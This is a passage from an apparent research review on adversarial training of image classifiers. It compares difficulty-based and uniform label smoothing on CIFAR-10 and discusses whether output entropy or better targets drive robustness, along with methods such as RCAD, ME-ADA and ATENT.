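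They also offer a theorem that the best target for each image is proportional to how strongly it shows robust features. The proof minimises an expression that is linear in the targets, within fixed limits. Such an expression reaches its minimum at one of the limits, so the derivation favours either no smoothing or maximum smoothing for each image, and the evidence for a gradual rule comes from the experiments.

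### Entropy or better targets

The comparison between DPLS and uniform smoothing comes closest to separating the effect of entropy from the effect of better targets. On CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, the average target for the true class was almost the same, 0.897 for DPLS and 0.900 for uniform smoothing. The uniform targets had an average entropy of 0.54 nats. The average entropy for DPLS depends on how difficulty is distributed, but given the average true-class target, it must lie between 0.37 nats (if every true-class target is either 0.5 or 1) and 0.56 nats (if they are all equal). DPLS gained about ten times as much robust accuracy as uniform smoothing, though its targets had about the same entropy or less.

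Part of DPLS's gain does not require soft targets. Giving hard images less weight raised accuracy under A³ by 1.4 points with ordinary one-hot labels, compared with 2.2 points for DPLS. Soft targets may account for the remaining 0.8 points, and they preserved a point of clean accuracy that reweighting lost. The TRADES results are less useful here because in that version DPLS also reduces the weight of hard images in the penalty on changed outputs.

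None of these studies fully isolates the effect of entropy. Lee and colleagues matched the targets but did not measure the entropy of the trained networks' outputs, which can differ from that of the targets when a network underfits or overfits. ADR changes the targets' entropy, their dependence on the image and their ranking of the wrong classes together. Jin and colleagues changed entropy without adding information about individual images, but did not use early stopping. A cleaner test would match output entropy across uniform, difficulty-based and similarity-based targets, choose the best checkpoint for each and attack them all with AutoAttack. Permuting the wrong classes' probabilities in a teacher's targets would also help, because this keeps the targets' entropy but removes the information about similar classes.

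### Entropy on perturbed inputs

A training method can also raise entropy away from the training images. Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, propose RCAD, short for reducing confidence along adversarial directions, to improve accuracy on clean images. For each training image $x$ it takes one large step along the gradient of the loss, to $\tilde x = x + \alpha \nabla_x L$, and minimises

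$$-\log p_y(x) - \lambda H\bigl(p(\tilde x)\bigr)$$

The step is about ten times as large as in adversarial training, so $\tilde x$ no longer looks like the original image. RCAD trains the model to be uncertain at this distant point, whereas adversarial training uses a nearby point and keeps the original label. The clean image keeps its one-hot label in RCAD, which makes it similar to the confidence-calibrated training of Stutz and colleagues, although that method flattens outputs within the attack budget.

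Setlur and colleagues argue that the gradient direction contains many spurious features, which match the training labels only by chance. In their account, a large step along the gradient exaggerates these features, and training the network to be uncertain about the resulting images teaches it to ignore them. Adding RCAD to existing regularisers improved clean accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, typically by one to three points, and training took at most 1.3 times as long as usual. On a CIFAR-100 training set cut to 2,000 images, RCAD with label smoothing was about three points more accurate than label smoothing alone. Label smoothing already raises entropy on the training images, so this gain suggests that raising entropy elsewhere has a separate effect. All these gains are in clean accuracy and are not evidence of robustness.

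Entropy plays a different role in some methods. ME-ADA, which Setlur and colleagues use as a baseline, searches for perturbed inputs with both high loss and high output entropy, but then trains the network to predict the original label on them. The "entropic" term in ATENT, a 2020 adversarial training method, concerns a probability distribution over perturbed inputs. That distribution can be broad even when the softmax output at each of those inputs is almost certain, so ATENT's results do not show whether less confident outputs improve robustness.
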